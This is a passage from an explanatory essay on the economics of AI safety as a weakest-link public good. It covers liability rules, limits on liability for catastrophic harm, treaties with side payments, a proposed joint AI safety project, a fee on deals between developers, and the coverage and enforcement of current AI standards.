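P′ is the slope of P. Suppose actor 2 meets the standard. If actor 1 is below it, another unit of effort brings actor 1 a net gain of (v₁ + v₂)P′(x₁) − c₁. This is more than c₂, because P′ is larger at lower levels of effort, so actor 1 raises its effort to x\*. It has no reason to go further, since effort beyond the other actor's is wasted.

Lower levels of effort can still be equilibria under this rule, but Varian expects the legal standard to act as a focal point, a level each actor expects the others to choose.

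The negligence rule also works under aggregate effort, but it requires the court to know the right level of care, whereas strict liability only requires it to measure the harm. Determining the right level of care is a serious difficulty for a new technology like AI, where experts disagree about which precautions are enough.

The court also needs authority over everyone involved. If it held the reluctant country to the joint optimum of 2.1 units, that country's payoff would fall from 0.3 to −0.4, which is worse than having no protection and making no effort. A government can impose such a rule on its own companies, but a country in this position wouldn't agree to it without compensation.

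### When nobody can pay afterwards

Liability deters only up to what the liable party can lose. Suppose a company worth $1 trillion has a 1% chance of causing $10 trillion of harm. The expected harm is $100 billion, but the company can lose no more than its own value, so its expected liability is $10 billion. It would turn down a $20 billion safety measure that removed the risk, even if the potential harm were twice as large.

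If a catastrophe kills everyone, there will be no court and nobody to compensate, so the threat of a lawsuit gives a company no incentive to prevent it beyond its existing wish to survive.

Compulsory insurance helps with smaller disasters, because an insurer can charge a careless company more or refuse to cover it. But the world's reinsurers, the companies that insure insurers, have less than $1 trillion of capital in total, so they couldn't pay for a $10 trillion catastrophe. The legal scholar Gabriel Weil proposed in 2024 that courts impose punitive damages for smaller AI accidents that could easily have been much worse. This would make a company pay for some of the larger risk while it still can, but only if its dangerous practices tend to cause smaller accidents first.

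The alternative is to penalise unsafe conduct before any harm occurs. If a company saves $1 billion by skipping a required safeguard, and inspectors have a 50% chance of noticing, the penalty has to exceed $2 billion to deter it. Most large companies could pay that, so the penalty can be a deterrent even when the danger is extinction.

### Weakest-link treaties and side payments

States can try to agree on a standard where no court can impose one. In *Public good agreements under the weakest‐link technology*, Caparrós and Finus (2020) model treaties whose members choose the level of protection that is best for them jointly, while outsiders choose for themselves. A treaty is stable if no member would gain by leaving and no outsider would gain by joining.

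A treaty that raises protection has to include the country that wants the least protection. Without payments between members, that country would do better to leave, so no such treaty is stable. If members can pay each other, there is always at least one stable treaty that raises protection.

The table applies their model to the five-country example. Keen countries value protection at 10 and reluctant ones at 2. The treaties allow side payments.

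| Countries | P without a treaty | Members of the stable treaty | P with the treaty | Total gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four keen, one reluctant | 0.50 | One keen, one reluctant | 0.83 | 8.5 |
| One keen, four reluctant | 0.50 | All five | 0.72 | 1.1 |

When four countries are keen and one is reluctant, one keen country pays the reluctant one at least 0.4 to raise its effort. The other three match the new level because it is in their interest, but they have little to gain from joining and helping to pay. When one country is keen and four are reluctant, protection would return to 0.50 if any member left, so the keen country pays all the others to stay.

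This fits the general result in *The Corona-Pandemic*, which summarises the model. A treaty covering every country is most likely to be stable when one or two countries want far more protection than the rest. Such a gap may exist between rich and poor countries in a pandemic. But the treaty also tends to bring smaller gains in the cases that favour stability.

Treaties are harder to sustain under aggregate effort. When members do more, outsiders usually do less, which makes staying out attractive.

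Experiments suggest that even identical countries need a weakest-link treaty, although in theory they don't, since they already agree on the best level. *The Corona-Pandemic* reports an experiment that used the payoffs from van Huyck, Battalio and Beil's game, in which effort ran from 1 to 7, but let players form teams. Everyone who joined had to confirm, and the lowest number any member proposed then applied to the whole team. A member could therefore propose 7 without the risk of making more effort than its teammates.

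In the experiment reported in *Institution formation in weakest-link games* (Caparrós, Blanco and Finus, 2025), players confirmed about 90% of the teams they started. The lowest effort was typically between 4 and 7 with teams, but soon fell close to 1 without them. The paper notes that the results still fell short of the best outcome, which standard theories predict once players can form an institution. The players all had the same payoffs, so the results don't show whether side payments would work in practice.

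### Mediators for intermediate rules

When a good is weaker-link or better-shot, countries may need to know which of them should contribute the most. Arce and Sandler propose an institution that privately tells each country how much to give.

In one weaker-link example, two countries can each contribute 0, 1 or 2 units, at a cost of 2 per unit. If both contribute 2, each has a payoff of 4. Left to themselves, one contributes 1 unit and gets a payoff of 1, while the other contributes nothing and gets 3. A mediator could instead choose with equal probability between asking both for 2 units, asking the first for 2 and the second for 1, or the reverse. Each country knows these odds but sees only its own instruction. If both obey, their average payoff is 3.67.

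A country asked for 1 unit can infer that the other has been asked for 2, and it does best to obey. A country asked for 2 doesn't know whether the other was asked for 1 or 2, and its expected payoff is 3.25 whether it gives 2 units, 1 unit or nothing. The arrangement is self-enforcing only in the sense that neither country gains by disobeying, so even a small extra cost of contributing would give a country asked for 2 a reason to give less.

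Real institutions can use events instead of secret instructions to decide who acts. Arce and Sandler give the example of peacekeeping, where Australia and its neighbours might respond to a crisis in the Pacific and European members of NATO to one in Europe. Countries agree on this division before they know where the next crisis will be, so they have less reason to argue about who will bear the cost.

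They also find that unequal costs can help. If one country's cost in the weaker-link example falls from 2 to 1 per unit, a new equilibrium appears in which that country contributes 2 units, the other contributes 1, and each has a payoff of 4.5. The old outcome, in which only the low-cost country contributes, is still possible, but it is now clearer which country should do more.

### A joint AI safety project

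Treating AI safety research as a best-shot good suggests pooling money in one large project. *International Institutions for Advanced AI*, by Ho and colleagues, proposes an AI Safety Project modelled on CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, and ITER, an experimental fusion reactor in France. The project would have its own engineers and computing power, and agreements with leading developers would give it access to their models.

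Developers may not want to grant this access, because researchers could copy a model or work out how to build a similar one. Ho and colleagues suggest limiting membership and giving researchers only the access they need. Researchers can test a model's behaviour by sending it questions, without its weights. Those who study its internal workings need the weights, but may be able to use an older model.

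The project could also take safety researchers away from the companies building the most dangerous systems, where they are well placed to adapt findings to their employers' models. Ho and colleagues suggest joint appointments, but remain unsure whether a central project would be the best use of these researchers.

CERN and ITER share costs in different ways. CERN's members pay mainly in cash, roughly in proportion to national income. ITER's seven members supply most of its components in kind, so one late or faulty component can hold up the whole machine. Dividing a best-shot project this way adds a weakest-link problem. An AI project would probably do better to collect cash and let one team choose how to spend it, with a second, independent team as a backup.

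Countries would also need a reason to pay for findings that everyone can use. Ho and colleagues propose publishing the safety findings but letting members own any other commercially valuable inventions or license them cheaply.

### A fee on deals between developers

Kapelko (2026), in *A Pigouvian Matchmaker Mechanism for De-escalating the AGI Race*, suggests funding safety research through a fee on cooperation between AI developers. A broker would arrange deals in which developers share computing power, data or designs, and would charge them the fee. A Pigouvian charge equals the harm an activity does to others. Here the harm is that cooperation makes AI more capable sooner, which leaves less time for safety research.

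Participation would be voluntary, so the broker's fee must be smaller than both the gain from the deal and the cost of arranging it without the broker. Developers who meet through the broker might make later deals privately. Kapelko expects the threat of exclusion from future deals to prevent this, since there are few developers to deal with.

The main difficulty is that the right fee may be too high for anyone to pay. Suppose a deal adds $20 billion to the combined value of two developers but brings deployment forward by five weeks. If the lost research time raises the chance of a $10 trillion catastrophe by half a percentage point, the deal's expected harm is $50 billion. A $50 billion fee would stop the deal, so the fund would receive nothing. A $10 billion fee would raise money but allow a deal that does more harm than good, unless the research it paid for reduced the risk by more than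 the deal increased it.

Kapelko builds on Tan's model and shows that enough safety research would eventually eliminate the "suicide region", in which countries deploy despite an expected loss. But this holds only if the research adds little to AI capability. If too much of it also makes systems more powerful, more deals won't help, and the fund has to choose different projects. The mechanism also doesn't restrain a reckless developer that refuses to take part.

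### Binding minimum standards for AI

If the least careful capable developer determines the risk, safety standards have to cover that developer and be enforceable. Three current measures differ greatly in coverage and enforceability.

| Measure | Who is covered | What can be enforced |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act's rules on general-purpose models | Companies that offer such models in the EU, wherever they are based | Fines, and orders to restrict, withdraw or recall a model |
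| Illinois's audit law | Developers within the state's legal reach | The legal duty to be audited |
| White House accord | The companies that signed it | Nothing, legally |

The EU's strictest duties for AI models apply to those that pose a systemic risk. The law presumes that any model trained with more than 10²⁵ calculations poses such a risk. Developers must test these models, reduce serious risks, protect the models from theft and report serious incidents. The European Commission can demand information and run its own evaluations. Since August 2026, it has also been able to fine developers up to 3% of worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher.

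Under the EU AI Act, the maximum fine for a company with $50 billion in revenue is $1.5 billion. With a 50% chance of detection, the expected fine is $750 million, which wouldn't deter a company that saved $1 billion by skipping a safeguard. The power to take a model off the European market is a stronger deterrent, because the company could lose far more in sales. But withdrawing a model can't bring back weights that people have already downloaded, and the Act doesn't cover military systems.

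Illinois's law requires the companies it covers to undergo audits. Like any state law, it has little power over a foreign developer that does no business in the state. State penalties can also be small compared with a large developer's revenue. California's 2025 frontier AI law, for example, caps them at $1 million per violation.

The six signatories of the White House accord are Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. The accord calls for internal controls, outside audits and a board committee at each company, the Associated Press reported. Of the three developers that received failing grades from the Future of Life Institute, only xAI signed. The EU's rules can apply to the other two, DeepSeek and Mistral, if they offer their models in Europe.

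A voluntary accord is least effective against a company that can profit by breaking its promises. Outside audits could expose such a company, but under the accord nobody can fine it or stop it from releasing its model.

None of these measures is global. Ho and colleagues suggest an international body that would set standards for advanced AI, help countries apply them and perhaps check that they do. Countries could refuse to import AI from places the body hadn't certified, much as they can keep out aircraft from countries that don't meet international aviation standards. They could also make access to advanced chips or models depend on joining. Both measures would use trade pressure to enforce a weakest-link standard, and would work best on developers that need foreign customers or hardware.

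A government that wanted AI mainly for its own military would be harder to influence. It might also refuse inspections for fear of revealing secrets, or doubt that its rivals were complying. Ho and colleagues think the large data centres needed for advanced AI could make violations easier to detect, but expect inspections to be difficult to negotiate. International standards take a long time to write, so a small group of countries with leading developers may have to start without the rest. That could protect people sooner, but countries left out of the early decisions might be less willing to join later.
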